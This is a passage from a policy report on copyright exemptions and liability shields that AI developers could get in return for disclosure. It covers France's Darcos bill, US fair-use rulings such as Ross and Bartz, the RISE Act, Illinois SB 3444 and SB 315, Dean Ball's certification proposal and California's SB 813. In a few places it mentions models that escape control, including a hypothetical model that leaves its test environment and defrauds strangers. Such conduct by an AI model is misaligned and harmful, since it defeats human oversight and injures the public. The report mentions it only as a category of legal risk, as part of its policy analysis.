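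France's Senate passed the bill unanimously on April 8, 2026, but it has stalled in the National Assembly. The Conseil d'État, which advises on draft laws, had given it a generally favorable opinion in March (Szczepanski, 2026, *Presumption of AI Use of Protected Works*). Deputies ran out of time to consider it in June (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale*). On November 18 the Assembly's cultural affairs committee adopted a compromise amendment (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*). The next day the far-right National Rally filed a series of further amendments. President Macron's party had already tried to slow the bill (Burnod, 2026, *PPL Darcos*). Time ran out again that day, and deputies never voted on it (Journal du Net, 2026, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*).

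The European Parliament's report on copyright and generative AI, adopted on March 10, 2026, takes up a similar idea but would tie the presumption more directly to a developer's failure to meet its transparency duties. *Presumption of use, or how to deal with ‘unfair use’?* (2026), from the picture agency trade association CEPIC, supports both efforts. According to Osborne Clarke's *Technology, Media and Telecommunications (TMT)* (2026), Parliament's report also asks the European Commission to create a way to pay rights holders for past uses and to develop a licensing market. These are requests because Parliament cannot propose such legislation itself.

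The European version gives developers a direct reason to publish a complete account of their data, because they could then avoid the presumption altogether. Under the French bill, even a developer that disclosed its data would face the presumption if its model produced something close to a protected work, but it could rebut it more easily.

### Fair use in the United States

American developers may not need an exemption, because US law already lets people use a copyrighted work without permission if the use is "fair." Courts decide whether it is by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was taken and the effect on its market. OpenAI told the British government that it could invest in the United States because fair use and other exceptions protect AI development.

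The first rulings on generative AI partly supported that confidence. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use when the models did not substantially reproduce them. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* reports that Judge Alsup, in *Bartz*, called the technology "spectacularly" transformative and rejected the argument that a flood of competing books would count as harm to the authors' market. The other judge, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, took that argument more seriously. He ruled for Meta largely because the authors had offered too little evidence, and suggested that others could win with a stronger case.

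The developer Ross Intelligence trained a legal search tool on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw by using its material for a very similar purpose. The ruling was the first by a US appellate court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

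Rights holders and their critics disagree about how broadly the decision applies. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, states the rights holders' view. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court was wrong to protect the headnotes and did a disservice to fair use. A chatbot that answers questions on every subject is less obviously a substitute for any one source than Ross's tool was for Westlaw. The decision also doesn't bind courts in New York or California, where authors and publishers have brought the largest cases. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026) reports that the parties' final briefs on fair use in the New York litigation against OpenAI were due on November 6.

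A developer that expects to win these cases has little reason to disclose its data in exchange for an exemption. Suppose it would owe $1.5 billion if a court ruled against its training, and a detailed public record of its data would cost it $100 million in labor and lost secrets. If it thinks it has a 5% chance of losing, the exemption saves it $75 million on average, so it declines. At 20%, the exemption saves it $300 million on average, so it accepts. Congress could therefore ask for much more disclosure after a few decisions like *Ross* than after a few like *Bartz*. If the Supreme Court ruled broadly for developers, Congress would have almost nothing left to offer and would need to mandate disclosure instead.

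Waiting for the courts is also risky for developers. A company about to spend billions on a model might accept a modest disclosure duty to remove even a small chance that a judge would later rule the training unlawful.

### Exemptions and licenses that require openness

A legislature could limit a copyright exemption to models that the public can use freely. The argument is that if developers may copy everyone's work without paying, everyone should share in the result. A strict version would require developers to release their models' weights, while a milder one would only require them to let people use the models for free.

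The milder version is weak because a company can offer a free chatbot while it keeps the weights, the data and the right to charge later. A release of the weights is easy to verify, but because weights include no list of training data, an exemption meant to inform authors would have to require data disclosure separately. (The EU's AI Act relaxes some documentation duties for open models but keeps the training summary.)

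Releasing a model openly also does not protect authors from competition. A free model that writes passable romance novels could hurt a romance novelist more than an expensive model would. Another company might build a paid product on the open model and so benefit from an exemption it could not have claimed itself.

British respondents raised a similar concern about research exceptions. RELX, which publishes journals and sells analytical tools, suggested requiring developers to license the original works before commercializing a model trained under the existing research exception. CREATe, a research center at the University of Glasgow, proposed freer use during research and development, followed by licensing and transparency requirements once a product enters the market. Either rule could also apply to open models, but a regulator would have difficulty tracing which products were built from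 which model after thousands of people had downloaded and modified the weights.

Rights holders can also ask for openness without a new law. In June 2025, Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind many of the licenses used for free online content, proposed a system called CC Signals. It would let people who hold large collections of material tell AI developers what they want in return for training on that material. They could ask for credit, for money or other support for the collection, for a contribution to the wider commons, or for the resulting AI system to be open.

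CC Signals would suit someone who maintains a free encyclopedia or a public archive and cares more about access than royalties. But the signals work mainly as a statement of norms, and they may not bind anyone in places where the law already allows training. If an American court finds that a use is fair, the developer doesn't need the owner's permission and can ignore the conditions attached to the work. A broad copyright exemption would weaken the signals in the same way, so a legislature that wanted to preserve them would have to make compliance with them a term of the exemption.

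Commercial licenses don't have this weakness if the developer needs something that only the owner can supply, such as a clean archive or a live news feed. The UK Government notes that licenses for training data sometimes include reporting or auditing requirements. An owner with enough bargaining power can therefore get both money and information, although the information may never reach anyone else.

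### What authors and developers object to

The rights holders' best argument is that disclosure does not compensate them. Disclosure is most valuable to an author who can use it to make a legal claim, and an exemption removes that claim. If a novelist reads that a developer lawfully copied all twelve of her books, she learns what happened but can no longer charge the developer for copying them. Historians and safety researchers may value the list, but she bears the financial loss.

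An opt-out answers part of this objection. She could refuse permission, check whether the developer complied, and sell a license to one willing to pay for the books. The UK's Independent Publishers' Guild reported that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it. But a single illustrator has much less leverage than a publisher, and the Creators' Rights Alliance warned that individual creators see little benefit from such deals.

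Another answer is to make developers pay for the exemption. An Indian government working paper from December 2025 proposed a compulsory license under which developers could train on any lawfully accessed work but would have to pay royalties, which collecting societies would pass on to copyright owners. The societies could use the disclosed data to work out whom to pay. But someone would have to set a fair rate, and many owners and developers would rather negotiate exclusive deals.

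Developers object that listing their data invites lawsuits. *Bartz* supports this objection, because the class included only owners of works on a list of what Anthropic had downloaded. A company that voluntarily publishes such a list spares plaintiffs much of the work of building a case.

An exemption would remove many of the claims that a disclosed list of training data could support, since proof of training would not harm a developer whose training was lawful. Developers would still be at risk if they used pirated copies, ignored opt-outs or built models that reproduce protected text, but the trade was never meant to protect them. Developers have more reason to fear disclosure when they have older models, because one that has since changed its practices might still reveal past copying when it describes its current data. A legislature could offer to settle past claims for a fixed payment,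 as long as the developer disclosed what it had used.

Developers could also let rights holders search a confidential index for their own works. Authors could then find out whether their work is in the training data without competitors seeing the full mix of sources. Researchers would benefit less, because they would learn little about the dataset as a whole.

### What the three-step test allows

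The Berne Convention and other copyright treaties limit the exemptions that countries can offer. Under their three-step test, an exception must be confined to certain special cases, must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rights holder's legitimate interests.

The British Copyright Council argued that both of the UK's proposed exceptions would fail every step, and cited a 2000 World Trade Organization ruling against the United States. The WTO panel rejected an American exemption that let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying, partly because most of the country's bars and restaurants qualified. It accepted a much narrower exemption for small businesses using ordinary home equipment.

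By analogy, an exception for scientific research has a good chance of passing, especially if it excludes models that generate competing works. A general exception for commercial training is harder to defend. Its supporters can argue that training extracts facts and patterns, which copyright doesn't protect, and that authors have not normally sold the right to analyze their books. The second argument weakens as more authors sell that right. The Copyright Alliance (2026), in a brief supporting the plaintiffs against OpenAI, argues that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. The brief concerns fair use, but the same evidence would help show that an exemption conflicts with normal exploitation.

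A practical opt-out makes a broad exception easier to defend, because owners can withdraw their works and license them. Payment can also reduce the prejudice to authors to a reasonable level. Disclosure can make an opt-out enforceable or show a collecting society whom to pay, but it helps less because it doesn't by itself compensate authors whose books were copied.

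## Liability shields in return for published safety and model documents

No treaty limits how far American legislatures can reduce AI developers' exposure to injury suits in the way that treaties limit copyright exemptions, so the terms of a liability shield depend mostly on how the bill is written. The RISE Act in Congress and SB 3444 in Illinois both offer protection in return for documents that developers write about themselves, but they cover different accidents and require very different documents.

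### The terms of the RISE Act

The immunity covers "errors" that occur while a licensed professional is using the product for a client. The bill before the U.S. Congress defines an error as either a failure to do something the product is represented as able to do, or a false, misleading or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. Without the shield, a developer would probably still win a negligence suit if nobody could have foreseen the harm, so the second definition protects developers in the cases they are most likely to lose.

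A company counts as a developer even if it only sells another firm's model under its own brand. Such a company may not know what data went into the model or what guiding document shaped its training. It could then qualify for immunity only if its supplier shared that information, which the bill does not require suppliers to do.

The model card has to follow industry standards and be at least as rigorous as the cards of the developer's peers. This requirement can tighten as the industry improves, without Congress amending the law. But a card with little detail is good enough if the peers' cards also have little detail. A court would also have to decide whether the peers of a small dosing-software company are other small companies or OpenAI.

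Developers may redact parts of the model specification, but only to protect trade secrets unrelated to the product's safety, and they must justify each redaction in writing. The bill gives no similar permission for the model card. A developer could probably redact instructions that give a medical assistant its distinctive tone, but not instructions on when to question an unusual dose. Many cases would be less clear, because most instructions for a medical product affect its safety somehow. Nobody has to approve a redaction in advance, so a dispute would reach a judge only after an injury. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* predicts that industry lobbyists will press for broader redaction rights.

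The developer must update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for harm that occurs after the deadline and that the missing update "proximately causes", meaning roughly that the harm was a direct and foreseeable result of the lapse.

The bill's immunity never covers willful misconduct or recklessness, which roughly means ignoring a known serious risk. The bill would override state-law claims that the immunity covers, but not claims based on fraud or knowing misrepresentation. A developer that knowingly published a false test result could therefore still be sued. One that carelessly published a wrong figure might argue that releasing a model card met the condition for immunity.

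The bill's start date, December 1, 2025, passed without a vote on the bill. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists it as still in the Senate Commerce Committee.

### The terms of SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms". These are incidents in which a frontier model causes or materially enables at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

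To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety and security protocol and, when it released the model, a transparency report. The protocol needs only "a high-level summary" of the developer's testing, its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its mitigations and its cybersecurity. The bill sets no minimum for any of these. For instance, a developer must state whether and how it will use outside evaluators, but it could state that it will use none. The transparency report identifies the model and summarizes the results of the tests the protocol called for.

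The redaction rule is much looser than the one in the RISE Act. A developer may make "appropriate redactions" to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information, whether or not the material concerns safety. It does not have to explain the redactions or show anyone the full text. A company could describe almost any internal test result as proprietary, so the published report might contain very little.

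The developer must also have followed its protocol, but only "prior to the release" of the model. On the most natural reading, a company that promised to monitor its model but stopped a week after launch would keep its liability shield. The developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

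SB 3444 offered several other routes to the same protection. A developer with a broadly similar protocol would qualify if it agreed to follow the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. It would also qualify if it signed an agreement letting a US federal agency evaluate its models and release information about those already on the market. In both cases the bill refers to a protocol the developer has "produced", not published. A company might have gained the shield by opening its models to federal evaluators, while the public learned only what the agency chose to release. That could be worthwhile because evaluators can find problems a developer has missed, but a family suing the developer would not necessarily see the results.

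Finally, the bill would treat a developer as compliant if it complied with another state's substantially similar safety law.

### One dosing error under both bills

Suppose a hospital chain uses the dosing tool that injured Reyes. The tool's developer also trained the underlying model, spending more than $100 million on computing, and published every document on time. On March 1 its engineers discover that the tool sometimes recommends ten times the correct dose for patients with weak kidneys. They tell no one outside the company. By mid-April the fault has seriously injured 120 patients, including Reyes, and their losses average $2 million each.

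The RISE Act applies if a pharmacist approved each dose. The developer has until March 31 to update its documents. If a patient is injured on March 20, she can't win a negligence suit against the developer, even though its engineers had known for almost three weeks about the fault that caused the injury. She would have to show that their silence was reckless, and would need the company's internal messages to prove it.

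Reyes is injured on April 10, after the deadline, but she still has to show that the missing update caused her injury, most likely by proving that her pharmacist would have read the warning and checked the dose. If he admits he never reads updates, the developer may keep its immunity. If the engineers had never investigated the early complaints, they would not have "discovered" the fault, and the 30-day period would not have started. The bill therefore gives a developer some reason to avoid looking for faults after launch.

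SB 3444 probably doesn't protect the developer in this version of the accident, because a pharmacist's approval looks like meaningful human intervention. The patients could bring ordinary negligence suits.

If the hospitals instead let the tool set infusion pumps by itself, the RISE Act is hard to apply, because it covers professionals who exercise independent judgment when they use a tool. But SB 3444 could apply if a person who set the pumps the same way could face a charge such as reckless conduct. The developer would then owe nothing unless it had itself been reckless or had intended the harm. It would keep its shield even though it warned nobody, since SB 3444 imposes no duty to update.

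The threshold of 100 victims oddly lets a careless developer owe less for injuring more people. If the fault injured 99 patients, the developer would owe $198 million. If it injured 120, the developer would owe nothing, rather than the $240 million it would owe without the shield. Legislators may have a reason to cap liability for disasters that could bankrupt a company, but a cap would still leave the developer with a substantial bill, while this shield removes all liability once the harm becomes severe.

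### OpenAI, Anthropic and the end of SB 3444

Senator Bill Cunningham presented SB 3444 at a hearing in April 2026. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) describes the bill as an initiative of OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the bill's approach as a way to reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state and local government relations called the bill's liability shield a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*).

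Legal scholars also criticized SB 3444. Gabriel Weil of Touro University told Munis that developers would get nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, the Drexel law professor, pointed out that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind, but under the bill victims' claims would.

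OpenAI backed away in May, when Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI wrote in testimony, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* published part of the testimony. Niedermeyer explained that the company had backed the bill as a step toward consistent safety rules, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the shield for an endorsement.

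This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. SB 3444 doesn't require any developer to publish anything. The protocol and the report are only conditions for the shield, so without the shield the bill would contain almost no obligations. OpenAI may have cared mainly about the provisions recognizing federal and European rules, but those were also ways to earn the shield.

By then the bill had already stalled. The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) status page. That usually ends a bill's progress for the year, though the legislature could in principle revive this one before the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

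### Disclosure and audits without a shield

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a different Illinois bill, SB 315, which imposes more duties than SB 3444 and offers no protection from lawsuits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. The law follows the same template as California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

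All three laws apply mainly to companies that train frontier models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The California and Illinois laws, but not New York's, forbid retaliation against employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic dangers.

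| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The main difference is that the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it has followed the law's rules on frameworks and transparency. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted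 copy of the report.

SB 315 also handles redactions more carefully than SB 3444. A developer may remove trade secrets or details that could endanger security, but it must generally describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. An auditor reads the full version, so redacting a bad test result merely to avoid embarrassment would be risky for the developer.

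SB 315, however, would do little for the 120 patients. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, cyberattacks, models that escape control, and unsupervised conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft. An accidental overdose probably fits none of these. Even if the developer broke the law, only the attorney general could sue for the penalty, and the money would go to a state fund. But the law expressly preserves the patients' existing rights and remedies, so they could still sue for negligence and perhaps use the developer's published framework as evidence of what it had promised to do.

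SB 315 is some evidence that large developers will accept disclosure and audits without a liability shield, though they may still want something else in return. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane of OpenAI argued similar laws in several big states would "de facto create a national standard". OpenAI and Anthropic both prefer a uniform rule to a patchwork. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that Anthropic was among those who recommended or requested amendments. The amendments delayed the effective deadline to 2028 and clarified that the bill creates no civil liability.

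Anthropic went further by also supporting a House bill that added duties to protect children from chatbots, according to *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026). The rest of the industry was less accommodating. New York's legislature had originally also passed an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of what *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) calls "heavy industry influence".

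These mandates make a shield like the one in SB 3444 very hard to justify. A developer that complied with SB 53 could have argued that it had complied with a substantially similar framework in another state, and so claimed the Illinois shield for documents California already required it to publish. Illinois would have gained no new information from those documents, whatever their quality.

The RISE Act would still add to what the three state laws require. Those laws concentrate on catastrophic risks, but a hospital needs to know how often a diagnostic tool misses a fracture and what instructions the tool receives before a physician types a question. None of the three requires developers to publish system prompts or the rubrics they give to human raters. The RISE Act also covers products from companies too small to fall under the state laws, which probably make many of the tools for doctors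 and lawyers.

### Defenses already in force in Utah and Texas

Some states have enacted narrower protections. Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, regulates chatbots that offer something resembling therapy. It gives an affirmative defense to a supplier that wrote a detailed safety policy, filed it with the state's Division of Consumer Protection and was complying with it at the time of the alleged violation. The supplier must also keep records on matters such as the underlying model and its training data.

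The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in the chatbot's development and how the chatbot responds when a user may be in danger. It must also provide for testing, before launch and regularly afterwards, to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk to users than a licensed therapist would. This is far more demanding than the condition in either bill, because the supplier must act on safety as well as document it. The supplier must also keep complying after launch, which SB 3444 does not require.

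Utah's defense is narrow, though. It is in the state's professional licensing code and seems designed to answer accusations such as practicing therapy without a license, rather than every suit by an injured user. The public also learns less than it would under the RISE Act, since the supplier files its policy with the state but keeps the supporting records.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in force since January 2026, ties its protection to a standard instead of a published document. The law prohibits certain uses of AI, such as intentionally encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through testing or outside feedback. It also has a defense if it discovers the violation through an internal review while substantially complying with a recognized risk framework, such as the one from the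 US standards agency NIST. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and he must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem.

TRAIGA's defense rewards companies for looking for faults, which the RISE Act's 30-day rule doesn't do. But the defense is probably worth little to most developers. The law's main prohibitions require intent, a company can often avoid a penalty by fixing the violation in time, and injured people can't sue under the law. A company facing so little legal risk has no strong reason to adopt an expensive framework just to gain the defense.

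No court appears to have ruled on either state's defense. The two defenses show that legislatures will pass conditional protections if they are narrow enough, but there is no evidence yet on whether these laws have made companies more careful.

### Who should bear the loss

Supporters of the RISE Act argue that professionals can't use AI responsibly without knowing who is liable when it fails and what its limits are. The bill's findings state that unclear liability is slowing the adoption of useful tools, and that professionals need information about a product to meet their duties to clients. For example, a pharmacist who knows that a tool performs poorly for kidney patients can check those doses by hand, which the developer can't do because it has no contact with the patients.

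American drug law already contains a version of this idea. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company generally meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their physician, who is expected to weigh the risks for each patient. The analogy supports the RISE Act's disclosure requirements, but not all of its immunity. The doctrine concerns warnings, so a patient can still sue a company that made a contaminated drug. The Act would also protect a developer that carelessly built a faulty product, provided it had published the required documents.

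Reyes's position shows the opponents' case most clearly. She can sue the pharmacist, but his insurance might cover only $1 million of her $2 million loss. If he acted reasonably, for example by relying on a convincing but false calculation from the tool, he owes her nothing, and under the RISE Act the careless developer owes her nothing either. The published documents might prevent the next accident, but they don't cover the cost of her dialysis. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he warned against letting a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", the Daily Herald reported.

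Legislators could also make liability clearer without granting immunity. In many states a jury can already divide responsibility, so that a developer 70% at fault pays 70% of the damages and the pharmacist pays the rest. Model cards would help the jury decide those shares well. Nobody knows the percentages until after an expensive trial, as supporters of a shield might point out, but a damages cap would make the developer's costs more predictable while leaving Reyes with some compensation.

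Others want to increase liability. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make frontier developers strictly liable. A bill in the Illinois Senate would have let people sue over defective AI designs and inadequate warnings, much as they can over a faulty appliance (Illinois General Assembly, summary of *SB3590*, 2026). In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

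The usual objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for accidents they could not have prevented, and might raise prices or withdraw tools that help far more people than they harm. This objection is strongest for products with modest risks and large benefits, such as a tool that catches prescription errors. It is weaker for models that could cause mass catastrophes, because a developer that can't afford to pay for the expected harm arguably shouldn't release the model.

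Strict liability would also reduce one of the risks of disclosure that shields are meant to offset. A court would no longer need to decide whether the developer was careless, so a document admitting that the tool sometimes gives tenfold doses would hurt the developer much less, although it could still help to prove causation or support punitive damages. A legislature could therefore combine strict liability with a disclosure mandate and make candid disclosure less risky for developers without taking away Reyes's claim. Developers would resist such a law far more than they resisted SB 315, so its sponsors would need many more legislators willing to defy the industry.

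## Liability protection or preemption in return for outside audits

Under the RISE Act and SB 3444, developers would earn liability protection mostly with documents they write about themselves. A certification scheme adds an outside examiner, whose verdict affects court cases involving the developer.

A government body designates private organizations as verifiers after reviewing their methods, staff and independence. A developer that wants protection chooses a verifier and submits to an examination, which may include model tests and a review of internal records. If the developer meets the verifier's standards, the verifier issues a certificate. When someone later sues over a harm, the developer presents the certificate, and the court presumes that the developer took reasonable care or, in a stronger version, dismisses the claim.

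Unlike a disclosure rule, this design can deny protection to a developer whose documents show poor test results, because a competent verifier would refuse to issue the certificate.

### Dean Ball's proposal

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) contains a detailed version of the idea. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the organization behind California's certification bill, but he wrote in his own name. He proposed a government commission that would license several competing verifiers. Each would write its own safety and security standards and audit its clients once a year.

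A certified developer could not be sued in tort (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence) if people misused its models to harm others. If a criminal used one of those models to write malware that shut down a hospital, the patients could not sue the developer for negligence. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Reyes, the patient who received ten times the correct dose, could probably still sue under Ball's proposal, because her pharmacist used the tool as its developer intended and her injury did not result from misuse. Ball would also leave developers liable if a model escaped from their test environment and defrauded strangers, and he would preserve claims under consumer protection and civil rights statutes. His liability shield therefore overlaps very little with the RISE Act's.

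Ball's main argument is that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. A power company may be liable when a neglected line starts a fire, but nobody sues it when a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Negligence liability depends on whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable. Ball argues that this test sets no workable limit on developers' liability, since intelligence underlies everything people do and almost any misuse is foreseeable in some sense.

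The analogy is weak because a power company can't tell what its customers are doing with their electricity, whereas a developer can monitor requests and train its model to refuse some of them. Ball himself lists monitoring and resistance to manipulation among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. He answers that verifiers would demand these safeguards before anyone was hurt, instead of leaving untrained juries to define them afterwards. Whether that is an improvement depends on how good the verifiers are.

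He also points out that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort cases, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs, while the federal program for people injured by vaccines delivers an estimated 85%. But that program pays victims and Ball's framework has no compensation fund, so the comparison is a better argument for creating a fund than for a safe harbor alone.

Ball suggests two weaker versions. The first would give full protection only for smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Above that level, the developer would have only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or nothing. This is nearly the reverse of SB 3444, whose protection would have started at $1 billion in property damage. The second would replace the safe harbor with a rebuttable presumption covering all tort claims. That presumption would apply to Reyes's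 lawsuit too, but she could still win. Ball expects some companies would not join on those terms.

When verifiers compete, developers may flock to the most lenient one. Under Ball's remedy, all of a negligent verifier's clients would lose protection if the commission revoked that verifier's license, including those that had done nothing wrong. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid lax verifiers.

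If one verifier had certified most of the large developers, a commission might hesitate to revoke its license, because doing so would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 initially offered much broader liability protection than Ball's proposal, but it ended as a voluntary program with almost no effect on liability.

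| Version | Effect of certification or an audit in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Affirmative defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | None |
| July 2026 onward, including the law | Evidence that is relevant but not conclusive |

The first version protected both the developer of a certified product and companies that used it, and it covered all injuries and property damage, not only those caused by misuse. Committee staff gave an example in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). If a company noticed serious safety problems in its certified self-driving software, put the cars on the road anyway and killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. Staff added that companies would have a reason not to investigate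 a certified product, since knowledge of its dangers might later help prove intent.

The safeguards on verifiers were weak. The attorney general had to designate at least one verifier and could not modify its plan, and each verifier would audit its own independence from the industry. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, estimated that only a handful of organizations were qualified, including itself.

Consumer Attorneys of California argued that the shield was unnecessary because a company that had followed a verifier's good standards could already tell the jury so. The group added that following poor standards should not defeat an injured person's claim.

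More surprisingly, the offer of legal protection did not win over the technology industry's trade groups. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were vague. TechNet, which represents technology companies, wanted the state to use established standards bodies and objected that the bill would give industry too little say.

McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a presumption that protected only developers. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) states that a plaintiff could overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. That standard is easy to meet, since any evidence good enough to prove carelessness would probably satisfy it. The committee's staff still warned that the change could make trials more complex, and put staff costs at roughly $10,500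 for each day in court.

By January 2026, McNerney had removed the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes the new version but gives no reason for the change. The most likely explanation is that the presumption had alienated consumer groups without gaining industry support. TechNet still opposed the bill, and now argued that it "lacks clear incentives".

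An Assembly committee added the current wording on lawsuits in July. In late August, McNerney dropped a planned state commission and its two tiers of safety standards. The amended bill passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and the Senate 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and it became law on September 9, 2026.

The law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

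So the developer of Reyes's dosing tool could tell the jury about its audit, but the jury could still find the developer careless. The clause changes little if Consumer Attorneys was right that courts could already hear such evidence.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued that companies might feel compelled to buy audits in case a jury held the lack of one against them. It asked the legislature to make clear that not having an audit can't by itself establish negligence. The law only partly does this, by declaring that it does not create liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard".

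The alliance also noted that the bill doesn't explain who identifies a standard or how. This problem became harder to avoid after McNerney removed the commission that would have written the standards. The outcome of the first lawsuit involving the clause may depend on whether the company's audit followed a qualifying standard.

Without legal protection in return, developers need other reasons to seek certification. The Judiciary Committee's staff suggested in 2025 that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of an incentive. California will now test that suggestion, though the results probably won't be known before 2028.

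Other states have also been cautious. Ohio's HB 628 proposes its own IVO system, Connecticut's SB 5 sets up a pilot program, and Virginia has passed a law to study the idea. In its letter in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), TechNet warns that developers could face several incompatible sets of best practices. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder, is more hopeful and suggests in Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California’s AI rules* that other states could copy SB 813 and create a policy "that can be national, even if it’s not federal". That would work best if states accepted one another's certificates. If each state designated its own verifiers under different criteria, a developer might need several audits to get the same benefit.

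### Preemption in return for mandatory audits

Congress can also offer preemption, as in the draft Great American AI Act, which would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization twice a year.

The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license these verifiers, set rules on conflicts of interest and receive the audit results. It could refer violations to the attorney general and suspend or revoke a verifier's license. Developers would have to give the verifiers timely access to unredacted documents, staff and records. The public would see only periodic reports that combine the findings.

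The verifiers would check whether a developer had complied with the law and whether its safety framework was adequate. If they checked only compliance, they would have to pass a company that fully complied with a weak plan.

Because preemption covers the whole industry, a company that failed its audit could face enforcement but would still be exempt from state rules, so only the penalties would give it a reason to behave well. Smaller developers would get relief from state laws without being audited. Under Ball's scheme, a company that failed its audit would lose its protection.

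How much the public gives up also depends on what the states would have done without preemption. If most of them would have copied the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois, they would lose little, because the federal audits would be more frequent than any those laws require. But AI changes a lot in three years, and a state that discovered a new danger in a model's design during that time would have to wait for Congress to act. The time limit at least forces Congress to reconsider the bargain.

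A ban on state AI regulation might also block lawsuits by people injured by AI, depending on its wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a law that stopped states from imposing their own safety "requirements" on certain medical devices also barred negligence suits over a heart catheter that federal regulators had approved after a full review. The Court reasoned that a jury's verdict can impose a requirement much as a statute does. If Congress wants injured people to be able to sue a developer for training its model carelessly, it should include a clause that preserves such claims.

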